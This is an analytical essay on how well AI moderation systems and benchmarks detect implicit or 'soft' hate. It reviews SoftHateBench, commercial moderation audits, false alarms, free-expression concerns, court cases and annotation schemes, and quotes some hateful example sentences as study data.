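Soft hate is an argument that leaves the hostile conclusion to the reader. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) describes how the writer starts from a belief that most people share, for instance that groups which increase crime harm the community, and then claims that a particular group increases crime in the town. Readers can easily add that this group harms the town and that a town should act against whatever harms it, and so conclude that the group should be expelled. The writer never said this and can deny having meant it.

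To test whether moderation systems detect such arguments, Su and colleagues took 4,745 hateful posts about 28 groups from older datasets and had a language model write three softer versions of each. The first is an argument that names the group, the second refers to the group only indirectly, and the third only hints at the hostility, often after a disclaimer. One original post is about setting fire to a woman's headscarf. The first version replaces this with the statement that secular states have banned Muslim women's headscarves from public institutions. The third is a comment that it is "telling" that such bans keep happening, with no group named.

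Su and colleagues ran twelve systems on the benchmark's 18,980 texts and measured how many each system classified as hateful. The table shows the average and the results for six of the systems.

| System | Original posts | Argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
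| Gemma3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |

On the original posts, GPT5-mini was about 20 percentage points ahead of LlamaGuard3-1B, a small model that Meta built for moderation. On the vaguest texts, GPT5-mini flagged half, while LlamaGuard3-1B flagged fewer than 30 of the 4,745 (under 1%). Testing only on the original posts would therefore badly underestimate the difference between the two models.

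Some of GPT5-mini's lead may come from its instructions. Like the other general-purpose LLMs, it received instructions to treat advocating exclusion or the removal of rights as hateful. The specialised models received only the text and applied the categories they had learned in training.

Detection also varied with the target. GPT5-mini flagged 97 per cent of the original posts about gay people and 85 per cent of the corresponding arguments. For "elites", it flagged 73 per cent of the originals and 20 per cent of the arguments, though there were only about 30 of these posts. Su and colleagues observe that hostility based on politics or class often resembles legitimate debate. Many definitions of hate speech do not include elites among protected groups, so a platform might not regard every unflagged post about them as an error.

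### How much of the drop comes from the test

Su and colleagues describe the original posts as a mixture of explicit and implicit hate, and *Latent Hatred* was one of their sources. The fall from 76.8 to 21.2 per cent compares hate that detectors usually recognise with hate that a language model was used to make harder to recognise, so it is not the difference between explicit and implicit toxicity that the formula requires.

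The way the researchers selected texts made lower scores on the softer texts likely. They kept an original post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it. This raised scores on the original posts, because several of those detectors, including HateRoBERTa and Qwen3Guard-4B, were also among the twelve systems tested. They kept a softer text only if two other hate speech classifiers failed to flag it, which removed some of the texts that would have been easiest to detect. GPT5-mini was not one of the eleven detectors, but its scores on the original posts also benefited because most detectors could recognise those posts.

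There is also some doubt about whether all the softer texts are hateful. Three trained annotators judged 500 sets of texts and decided by majority whether a reader could infer a hostile view from each text:

| Version | Annotators could infer a hostile view | Annotators could identify the group |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| Group named indirectly | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Hostility hinted at | 64.0% | 68.0% |

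If this sample is representative, a system that agreed with the annotators on every text would flag only 64 per cent of the vaguest ones. GPT5-mini flagged 49.8 per cent. If all of those were valid, it found 78 per cent of the valid texts. The same calculation gives at most 33 per cent for the average system. Invalid texts could therefore explain much of GPT5-mini's shortfall, but the average system would still miss at least two-thirds of the valid soft hate.

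The main test is also limited because it contains only texts meant to be hateful, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Qwen3Guard-4B flagged more texts when the group was named indirectly than when it was named outright, and more than it did among the original posts. It may be good at recognising coded references, or it may flag vague references to groups whether or not they are hostile. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no harmless texts of the same kind.

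Su and colleagues included harmless texts in a smaller comparison. They did not publish its false-alarm rate, but three models' accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test in which half the texts were harmless and the rest came from the vaguest version. If the test was split that way, GPT5-mini wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless texts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B flagged almost none. These texts were fairly easy to recognise as harmless because they argue for the opposite conclusion, for example that a group should be welcomed. A news report about headscarf bans would be a harder test because it could state the same facts as the soft hate without supporting hostility towards anyone.

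To find out why models miss soft hate, Su and colleagues also gave three LLMs the texts again with the unstated premise added. Qwen3-4B's detection rate for the vaguest texts rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent, and to 94.2 per cent when they also added the general rule that leads from the premise to the conclusion. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the argument.

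This result is limited evidence of reasoning because Qwen3-4B may simply have reacted to the missing premise once it was supplied. In the example about crime, that premise is that the group harms the community, which is itself an openly hostile claim. Researchers could test this by showing the model the premise alone and checking whether it flags it just as often. They could also ask the model to infer the premise and then classify the text, which is closer to what a moderation system would have to do.

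The texts at least look realistic. When Su and colleagues mixed 155 of them with 155 real examples of soft hate from X, annotators could tell which were real only 57.1 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But this realism does not show how common soft hate is. If, for example, one in ten hateful posts on a platform were like the vaguest texts and the rest like the original posts, GPT5-mini's recall would fall from 92 to 87 per cent, and LlamaGuard3-1B's from 71 to 64.

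### Commercial moderation services

An audit of five commercial moderation services avoids some of these problems because it used existing datasets that also contain harmless texts. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent the services texts from four datasets in 2024. They describe Civil Comments and HateXplain as explicit, and ToxiGen and SBIC (which Wiegand and colleagues call SBFrames) as implicit. The table shows the share of hateful or toxic texts that each service missed.

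| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 20% | 52% | 25% |
| Google | 2% | 4% | 36% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 10% | 64% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 9% | about 54% | 53% |
| Perspective | 21% | 21% | 75% | 55% |

The miss rate given here for OpenAI on ToxiGen corrects the published 33.2 per cent, which is inconsistent with OpenAI's published accuracy of 70.3 per cent. Half the texts were harmless and OpenAI wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of those, so an accuracy of 70.3 per cent implies that it missed about 54 per cent of the hateful texts. The other services' figures are consistent with their accuracy.

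Every service missed a larger share of the toxic texts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. The five services' average miss rate was about 15 per cent for the explicit datasets and 48 per cent for the implicit ones. Google missed the least overall, partly because it flagged far more harmless texts than the other services did.

These rates can replace the invented ones in the opening example. If 40 per cent of toxic posts were implicit, Perspective's results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen would give it a recall of 79 per cent on an explicit-only benchmark and 57 per cent over all toxic posts. Amazon's results on Civil Comments and SBIC would give it 92 and 85 per cent. The explicit-only benchmark would overstate recall by 22 percentage points for Perspective and 7 for Amazon, so the error depends heavily on the service and on the kind of implicit toxicity.

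The datasets differ in more than explicitness. Comments in Civil Comments average 48 words, which gives a classifier more information, while ToxiGen texts are short and machine-written. Ocampo and colleagues also found that many hateful texts in ToxiGen are explicit. The audit therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from implicitness alone.

Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the services' scores to find words that influenced their mistakes. In ToxiGen, "lucky" and "health" were among the words that most often led OpenAI's service to miss hateful texts. A service that gives such words too much weight can miss a hostile claim because it is phrased pleasantly.

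The choice of threshold probably accounts for some of the misses too. In a random pair of ToxiGen texts, one hateful and one harmless, Perspective would score the hateful text higher about 83 per cent of the time. Yet it missed 75 per cent of the hateful texts at the threshold used in the audit. Many veiled attacks must therefore have scored higher than harmless texts but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless texts.

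OpenAI has since replaced the moderation model in the audit. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on texts written by LLMs. Both had an F1 of 0.838, and recall was 84.8 per cent for the old version and 85.4 per cent for the new one. The comparison does not separate explicit from implicit hate, so the new version could be better at one and worse at the other, but it gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

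### Where the gap has narrowed

The clearest progress is in general-purpose LLMs given a definition of hate in the prompt. On *Latent Hatred*, Brook and Markov asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tweets, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.70. A small classifier trained on four-fifths of the dataset reached 0.72, and 0.75 when Gemini supplied background on each tweet. In Su and colleagues' comparison, GPT5-mini reached 0.80 on texts from the same dataset. The test samples and prompts may differ, but this suggests that a newer LLM can do better than a classifier trained on the dataset.

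A gap remains even for GPT5-mini, which correctly classified 95 per cent of the texts from HateCheck, where most sentences are plainly worded, but only 81 per cent of those from *Latent Hatred*. Some of this gap may never disappear, because the people who labelled *Latent Hatred* often disagreed, and no system can match inconsistent labels perfectly.

Some openly available LLMs now miss almost none of the clear cases in ToxiGen. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, selected 100 texts that people had rated as clearly toxic and 100 that they had rated as clearly harmless:

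| Model | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72% | 1% |

Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the toxic texts because it flagged almost every text it was given. Qwen2.5-32B was more of a real improvement. It missed 5 per cent of toxic texts, while the commercial services had missed between 36 and 75 per cent, but it also flagged about one in five harmless texts. LLMs made the same error with Turkish sarcasm in Metin and Keküllüoğlu's test.

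OLMo-2-7B failed to flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" as toxic, while Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B both flagged it. The sentence is openly hostile and counts as implicit only under the word test. Some failures on "implicit" benchmarks are therefore failures to detect open hostility phrased without offensive words. Newer LLMs handle such sentences better, so their scores on these benchmarks can rise without much improvement on sarcasm or coded references.

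Hu also tested GPT-5.4-mini, but the paper itself reports only the model's average results over seven benchmarks, which include attempts to trick chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts. The model missed 19 per cent of the harmful texts and flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The older GPT-4.1-mini missed more of the harmful texts (25 per cent) but flagged fewer of the harmless ones (6 per cent).

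Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples have made less progress. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, a 2026 paper on improving them, a standard BERT model trained on SBIC scored 84 per cent on other texts from SBIC but only about 60 per cent on *Latent Hatred* and on another hate speech dataset. The paper's best training method raised BERT's score on *Latent Hatred* by about three points. These classifiers can learn to recognise the kinds of implicit hate in one dataset without becoming much better at recognising other kinds.

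Such a classifier can score well even on a dataset of mostly explicit comments. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one classified 94 per cent of 4,000 comments from Civil Comments correctly but missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones (38 per cent). The paper describes the missed comments as indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, but it does not count each kind, so some may have been explicit.

Dedicated moderation models vary widely in how much harmful text they miss. On six of Hu's benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 35 per cent of harmful texts, ShieldGemma 9B missed 50 per cent, and WildGuard 7B missed 11 per cent. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, so many of its misses reflect that narrow policy rather than difficulty with indirect language. WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

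LLMs seem to handle implicit hate better when they take additional steps before the final decision. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, tested four datasets in English and Chinese and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 with a plain prompt did worse than methods that first produced explanations or arguments. One of their examples is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved Africans whom traders threw overboard. A model that first explains the allusion is more likely to detect the hostility.

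In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a moderating model takes input from other models that represent particular communities. This set-up balanced missed hate against false alarms better than ordinary prompts did, but it still failed on stereotypes that required wider social or political knowledge. Both approaches require more computation per post, which matters to a platform that checks millions of posts.

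Commercial models given no examples also missed many hateful memes in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes. Gemini 2.5 Pro often read the dialect and recognised the picture correctly, but treated sectarian or misogynistic attacks as humour. Better text and image recognition would not fix that error, because the model misjudged the meaning of memes it had read correctly.

None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may miss less. To find out, researchers need a tool that can recognise implicit toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tests a method that steers a language model away from toxic words as it writes. It reports that 98.5 per cent of the model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts were safe.

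The figure of 98.5 per cent safe continuations comes from Perspective, which missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen in the commercial audit. If 6 per cent of the continuations had been hateful and Perspective had missed three-quarters of those, it would still have classified 98.5 per cent of all the continuations as safe.

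## False alarms, free expression and other ways to set the scope

A system can catch more implicit toxicity by flagging more posts of every kind, as Llama-3.1-8B did when it flagged nearly every text in Hu's test. On a platform, each false alarm could remove something a person had a right to say. Anyone who wants benchmarks to cover implicit toxicity therefore has to answer the argument that this could restrict free expression.

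### The argument for rules about words

Suppose a platform bans slurs, obscenities and open threats. Users can check a post against the rule before they publish it, and a moderator who removes it can point to the offending words. If the user appeals, everyone can see the words in dispute.

Users find it harder to predict what breaks a rule against implied hostility, because the offence depends on what a reader infers. Whoever draws that inference for the platform, whether a moderator, an annotator or the developer who writes a model's prompt, also gains power over what others may say. Cautious users may avoid any subject on which someone could misread them, such as immigration or religion.

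*Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law* (Young, 2025) discusses such a misreading in Erlam v Rahman, a 2015 English court case in which one side accused an opponent of coded racism. The judge concluded that the code existed only in the accuser's mind, and noted that people can claim to find a racist message in a completely innocent statement.

Because most posts are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. In the audit of commercial services, OpenAI's service missed about 54 per cent of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless ones. If 200 of 10,000 posts were toxic, a system with these error rates would find 92 of them and wrongly flag 549 harmless posts, so six out of seven flags would be wrong. Everyday posts would probably cause fewer false alarms than ToxiGen, whose harmless texts are about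 minorities, but harmless posts would still far outnumber toxic ones.

This is a serious case for caution, but it supports a narrow scope only if rules about words flag much less legitimate speech than broader rules do.

### Rules about words also misfire

Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets containing "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that 76 per cent opposed the claim. A filter that removed every tweet with this phrase would have wrongly removed those 38 tweets, so its precision on this sample could not have exceeded 24 per cent. The sample is small and covers a single phrase, but it illustrates a general difficulty, since people who argue against a hostile claim usually have to repeat it.

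The tweets support part of the free-expression argument, since a careless attempt to remove a hostile claim would also silence people who criticize it. But to spare those critics, a system has to work out what they think of the claim. Wiegand and colleagues note that an emoji or an interjection such as "wow" may be the only sign that a writer rejects it. A system therefore needs to interpret posts to protect innocent ones as well as to detect veiled attacks.

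The commercial audit provides broader evidence. The table shows the share of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged.

| Service | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 44% | 7% | 13% |
| Google | 58% | 77% | 39% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 61% | 16% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 41% | 6% | 9% |
| Perspective | 3% | 42% | 1% | 22% |

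All five services had their highest false-alarm rate on HateXplain, a dataset of explicit hate, probably because many of its harmless posts contain rude words or the names of groups. "Coward", "loser" and "gay" were among the words that contributed most to the false alarms. A benchmark limited to explicit hate can therefore still contain many harmless posts that systems mistake for hate.

Hartmann and colleagues read 928 of the false alarms from HateXplain and ToxiGen to find out what had gone wrong. Combining their results for the five services gives these approximate shares:

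| What the researchers found | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|
| A descriptive statement, for example about discrimination | 18% |
| A neutral sentence that named a group | 17% |
| A slur in a text that was not hateful | 13% |
| Dialect or a reclaimed slur | 11% |
| Counter-speech, which criticises hate | 8% |
| Hate after all, in the researchers' view | 7% |

The rest included cases the researchers could not decide. Microsoft's service flagged "latinos are NOT less intelligent than white americans", and Amazon's flagged a report that many Americans view Jews unfavourably. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people as toxic. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

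In another experiment, Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of group names by replacing the name of a minority in each sentence with that of a majority group and changing nothing else. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences scored an average of 0.24 higher for hate with the word "gay" than with the majority term. Few users would expect the word to count against them, so these systems lack the predictability that the argument for narrow rules requires.

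Unlike the services, which are trained classifiers, a published word list would be fully predictable, and a defender of narrow rules could cite this as an advantage. But the list would also flag reclaimed slurs, quoted insults and friendly swearing. People who use such words among themselves would know that the filter would remove their posts, but knowing this would do little to make the removal fair.

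One compromise is to consider context only in the writer's favour. A post would need to contain a listed word or an open threat before the platform could act, and a model or moderator would then check whether the context made it harmless. Meta's use of LLMs to review planned removals works in a similar way. The compromise keeps the rule predictable and spares many innocent posts, but it leaves veiled attacks up.

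### Disagreement between systems and between people

Whether a platform removes a post can depend on which company's model it uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, a 2025 study by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, compared seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and several LLMs, on more than 1.3 million generated sentences. The systems often gave the same sentence markedly different scores, and the differences were larger for some target groups than for others.

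This supports the free-expression argument, but services also disagree about text that isn't veiled. In the commercial audit, false-alarm rates ranged from 41 to 77 per cent on HateXplain's openly hateful posts and harmless texts. Part of this variation comes from differing thresholds, which may lead two services to disagree about a post even if they rank posts in the same order.

People disagree too. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, asked 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans to act as moderators. Each saw eight invented social media posts about women, Muslim immigrants or political camps. The posts contained discrimination, vilification, insults or threats of violence, in a moderate or an extreme form. Participants could choose several penalties or none.

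Americans wanted no action from the platform on 47 per cent of the posts, and Germans on 37 per cent. Participants were 34 percentage points more likely to want the platform to act on extreme insults than on moderate discrimination, and 55 points more likely to want it to act on extremely violent posts. They wanted no penalty for most posts that expressed discrimination, even extreme discrimination such as "Muslims should be deported".

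That sentence contains no offensive word, so it would count as implicit under the word test. A platform that removed everything a broad benchmark labels toxic would probably go further than many of these participants wanted. But participants did not agree on narrow rules either. No more than 52 per cent wanted the platform to delete the explicitly threatening message "Women should be punched in the face".

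The experiment provides little evidence about sarcasm or coded hate, because the posts stated their claims openly and Munzert and colleagues did not test satire or memes. They collected the answers in 2019, and opinions may have changed since. They also measured which penalties people wanted, not what people thought a system should be able to recognise. Someone can want software to detect calls for deportation, perhaps to study how common they are, without wanting a platform to delete them.

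One result does support the worry about biased interpreters. American participants judged attacks on their own political side to be more hateful than attacks on the other side. A platform that relied on annotators from one political camp could build that bias into its system while calling the labels neutral.

### How courts and platforms judge implied meaning

Courts regularly decide what people implied. In McAlpine v Bercow, an English defamation case from 2013, the High Court considered Sally Bercow's tweet "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? *Innocent face*". When she posted it, the news was full of speculation about which senior politician had committed child abuse. The court rejected her claim that the question was neutral. It held that "innocent face" made the question insincere, so readers who knew the news would take it as an accusation.

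The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in a case about a pun. The French politician Jean-Marie Le Pen had made a joke about Roma people that relied on the verb "voler", which means both "to fly" and "to steal". A French court fined him for insulting an ethnic group, and he complained that the fine violated his freedom of expression. The European court rejected his application in 2017, concluding that he had intended the remark to stigmatise Roma people.

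However, courts do not accept every such claim. In Miller v Turner (2023), an English judge saw a "discernible signal" of antisemitic tropes but did not find hate speech or incitement that could be recognised objectively. She accepted that harassment by "batsqueak or dogwhistle" could be unlawful in a stronger case. In 2022, the European court protected a Portuguese councillor who had published cartoons of a female politician as a half-naked pig. It called the stereotypes regrettable but found that his criminal fine could discourage political satire.

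These cases weaken the claim that nobody can apply a rule about implied meaning fairly. But the judges heard both sides, knew who had spoken and could examine the circumstances. The Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations guide to deciding when speech is criminal incitement, includes tests of the social context and the speaker's status and intent, as well as the content. A benchmark of isolated sentences contains only the content. Young argues that the legal threshold can be too high for subtle messages, but that wider laws on implicit speech could suppress legitimate expression. She therefore prefers combining platform rules with education in media and law.

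Platforms can set stricter rules than the state, but they have to apply them much faster. The Oversight Board's 2022 *Knin cartoon* decision concerned an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper" that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. In it, rats take over the Croatian city of Knin until a piper lures them into a tractor and they disappear forever. The video never names the people the rats represent.

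A viewer who knows the region's history can work this out. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory until Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. The piper comes from Čavoglave, a village associated with an anti-Serb song, and the rats sing about a Serbian wartime leader. Viewers' comments under the video showed that they understood the comparison.

Users reported the video 397 times, and it had more than 380,000 views. In about 40 reviews, Croatian-speaking moderators found no violation. The Oversight Board suspected that the moderators thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta first decided that the post broke no rule, then that it broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and finally that it broke the letter as well.

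A narrow reading of the rule had therefore not made its meaning clear, even to the company that wrote it. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta explain that the policy covers implicit references to protected groups "when the reference would be reasonably understood". This test covers posts that leave out the group's name, but it does not let a moderator remove a post because one reader found a hidden message in it. Someone still has to decide which readers count, because a Croatian audience would recognise the tractor and most other people would not.

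Meta announced an overhaul of its moderation rules in January 2025 and renamed the hate speech section "hateful conduct". According to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, the new version allows considerably more content and no longer states that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". Meta relies on the section explaining a rule's purpose when it makes "spirit of the policy" decisions, so removing part of that explanation leaves it less basis for acting on cases that the wording does not cover.

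In 2026, Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy defines hateful conduct as a direct attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or gender identity. It does not cover attacks on concepts or institutions. The word "direct" does not settle whether the writer has to name the group, because the 2022 policy also used it and the Oversight Board still applied that policy to the attack on Serbs that did not name them. Political views are not among the listed characteristics, so a benchmark that labels political intolerance as toxic would not match Meta's policy.

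### Separate scores and separate datasets

Benchmark builders could include both explicit and implicit toxicity and publish a separate score for each, without having to decide what platforms should remove. A platform that bans only explicit attacks could then ignore the implicit score, while one with broader rules could use both scores to see how well a system would enforce them.

Each score needs its own false-alarm rate, because a system can make opposite errors on the two kinds of text. OpenAI's results in the commercial audit are an example:

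| Dataset | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (explicit) | 9% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (implicit) | about 54% | 6% |

A single average would make the service look moderately good at both. The separate figures suggest that a developer should worry about wrongful removals when posts contain offensive words and about missed attacks when they do not. Measuring this properly requires harmless texts that resemble the hateful ones, as the harmless Turkish sarcasm did.

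With separate scores for explicit and implicit hate, readers can see weak detection of implicit hate that would be lost in an average. Two benchmarks could still draw the line differently, with one counting "Immigrants are rats" as explicit and the other as implicit. Each score also needs enough examples to be reliable. If a system finds half of 43 implicit texts, roughly the number in the Persian test set, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 texts, it would be about 5 points.

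Developers may also use the labels beyond the benchmark, by training a classifier on them and deleting whatever it flags as toxic, as someone could do with TextDetox's collection of single texts. Benchmark builders can reduce this risk by giving implicit cases their own label, so that a developer has to choose deliberately to treat them like slurs or threats.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend a separate dataset for each subtype of implicit abuse, which would divide the material further. Researchers would train a classifier on each dataset, and a final classifier would combine their predictions. A dataset of abusive comparisons, for instance, could contrast "You look like the back end of a bus" with "You look like you have slept badly".

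The specialised classifiers are hard to combine because each adds its own false alarms. Suppose nine classifiers each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless posts, and their errors are independent. If the platform acts whenever at least one classifier flags a post, it will wrongly act on 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 per cent, of harmless posts. The final classifier would have to learn when to overrule the others, which requires a realistic mixture of posts that the separate datasets do not provide.

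Some posts also fit no subtype, while others fit several, such as a sarcastic joke based on a stereotype. A dataset of known stereotypes may not help with new ones. Wiegand and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on "Asian children are intelligent" is unlikely to recognise "All Asian people lie", because the two sentences differ in meaning, tone and structure. Separate datasets are therefore most useful for finding out what a system cannot do, and less useful as a complete design for moderation.

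### Labels that spell out the implied claim

Most datasets record only that a text is toxic, or which type of toxicity it contains. *A Position Paper on Toxic Reasoning* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) proposes that annotators also record why the text is toxic. It distinguishes four things a definition of toxicity can depend on: why the author wrote the message, what effect it has, which words it contains and what it conveys. Perspective's definition, for example, depends partly on effect, because it includes whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion.

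Schouten and colleagues prefer to define toxicity by what a message conveys rather than by its effect. To judge an effect, an annotator has to imagine how readers will react, and usually has to work out the meaning first. Any disagreement about the effect then adds to disagreement about the meaning.

Their scheme, which they call toxic reasoning, has two main parts. The first is the content of the implied claim. It attributes a situation, a quality or a behaviour to a person or group, and may be positive or negative. The second is the attitude of different people to that claim:

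- whether the author believes it, wants it to be true or intends to make it true
- whether a typical person would believe it or want it to be true
- whether an expert would believe it.

The scheme would separate the tweets that repeat an anti-gay claim from those that endorse it. These three examples are invented:

| Tweet | Claim | Does the author believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Homosexuality is unnatural." | Gay people are unnatural | Yes |
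| "My uncle says homosexuality is unnatural. He's wrong." | Gay people are unnatural | No |
| "Homosexuality is unnatural, says a man with a pacemaker." | Gay people are unnatural | Probably not |

A word filter treats all three alike. With the extra labels, a developer can see whether a system failed to detect the claim or failed to detect the author's rejection of it.

The scheme can also show that a category is unclear. Schouten and colleagues applied it to the categories of *Latent Hatred*. They describe a threat as a claim that something bad will happen to the target, made by an author who believes the claim and intends to make it come true. Someone who demands the expulsion of an ethnic group wants it to happen but usually has no power to do it, so Schouten and colleagues class the demand as incitement. *Latent Hatred* gives "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as an example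 of threatening language, but by the same reasoning it would be incitement.

Annotators would also record whether the implication comes from a choice of words, the ordinary meaning of a sentence or the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a woman deserves to be hit in the face with a chair, and another replies, "A brick is more effective." The reply is violent only in context, so annotators would have no good way to label it if a benchmark separated the two messages.

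The scheme's main advantage for free expression is that a user could contest a specific interpretation. "You implied that all refugees are criminals" is easier to answer than "Your post is toxic", and a moderator could check whether the post really implies it. But someone still has to formulate the claim, and a hostile or careless interpreter could attribute one that the user never intended.

Some categories also require annotators to judge whether a claim is true. Under the scheme, a majority group's complaint about discrimination counts as hateful grievance only if, among other things, an expert would not believe it. The scheme usefully makes this judgement explicit, but annotators may still disagree about who the experts are or what the evidence shows, especially on political subjects.

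The number of questions could also reduce agreement between annotators. If two annotators agreed 90 per cent of the time on each of the six attitudes, independently of the others, they would agree on all six only 53 per cent of the time. Schouten and colleagues do not want every dataset to use the full scheme. They suggest that builders define their existing categories in its terms and ask annotators occasional control questions, such as whether the label "threat" means that the author intends to harm someone.

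The proposal had no annotated dataset or test results when it appeared in March 2026, so nobody knows how well annotators would agree or whether the labels would improve detection. It also fits some kinds of toxicity badly. Slurs are easier to identify by the word alone. Condescending explanations to women are insulting because of their apparent motive, so annotators would still have to judge why someone wrote the message.

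### Explanations for moderators

Spelling out an implied claim can also help people who make moderation decisions. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 454 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker judged ten subtly toxic posts, ten that looked toxic but were harmless, and ten easy ones. In one of the subtly toxic posts, the writer tells someone to have a boy carry an object because it is too heavy for her. The explanation for this post was that it implies women are physically weak.

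The researchers randomly assigned workers to see no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, explanations by GPT-3.5, or explanations written by two of the researchers. Workers chose between four labels, from allowing a post to blocking it for everyone. The table shows how often they chose the correct label.

| Help provided | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy | All posts |
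|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

Expert explanations raised workers' accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and machine explanations raised it by 2.4 points. There were only ten such posts, so expert explanations helped the average worker label less than one more post correctly. Workers who saw expert explanations still mislabeled almost half of these posts.

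The machine explanations brought no overall improvement, because workers made more mistakes on harmless posts that looked toxic. Only 60 per cent of GPT-3.5's explanations of the subtly toxic posts were accurate. One post was a joke that a dating site and a family history site are the same thing in Alabama. GPT-3.5's explanation described it as a joke about two unrelated websites and left out the suggestion that people there marry their relatives. Of the workers who saw this explanation, 39.8 per cent labelled the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who saw none.

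Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 accurately explained 80 per cent of the subtly toxic posts, and current models may do better. But the researchers did not test whether GPT-4's explanations helped workers. The result for expert-written explanations may also be too optimistic for a real platform, because the researchers who wrote them already knew the correct labels, so workers could improve simply by following the label that an explanation hinted at.

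The correct answers are also open to dispute. More liberal participants scored higher than more conservative ones. They may have been better at recognising prejudice, or their views may have been closer to the researchers' definition. An explanation that persuades moderators to adopt a definition makes their decisions more consistent but does not show that the definition is right.

### Human review and milder action

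Platforms can also reduce wrongful removals by sending doubtful posts, those near the threshold, to a human reviewer instead of having the software decide every case.

Human review only helps with posts that the software marks as doubtful. If a classifier gives a coded attack a low score, no moderator will see it unless someone reports it. A report does not guarantee a better decision either. After several moderators had cleared the Knin video, Meta's system automatically rejected at least one further report. More reviewers would not have helped if they all read the rule the same way.

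Careful review also takes time. In the *BIASX* experiment, the median time per post was 10.6 seconds without an explanation and about 15 seconds with one. At those speeds, a platform that sends 20,000 doubtful posts a day to reviewers would need about 59 hours of work a day without explanations and 83 with them. The platform could save time by showing explanations only for difficult posts, but it would first have to identify them. Moderators may also trust a score or explanation too readily, in which case human review adds little to the software's decision.

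Mistakes are less serious when a platform adds a warning to a post, stops recommending it or restricts it by age instead of deleting it. The labels in *BIASX* were designed for a system that blocks only hate speech and calls for violence, and takes milder action against stereotypes and aggressive language. This approach also suits the participants in the study by Munzert and colleagues, who wanted stronger penalties for violent posts than for discriminatory ones.

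Some of these measures raise their own free-expression problem. Users can see that a platform has deleted a post and can appeal, but they may never find out that it has shown a post to fewer people. They may then start to suspect suppression everywhere, as many TikTok users do. To address this, the platform would have to tell users when it reduces a post's distribution and let them challenge the decision.

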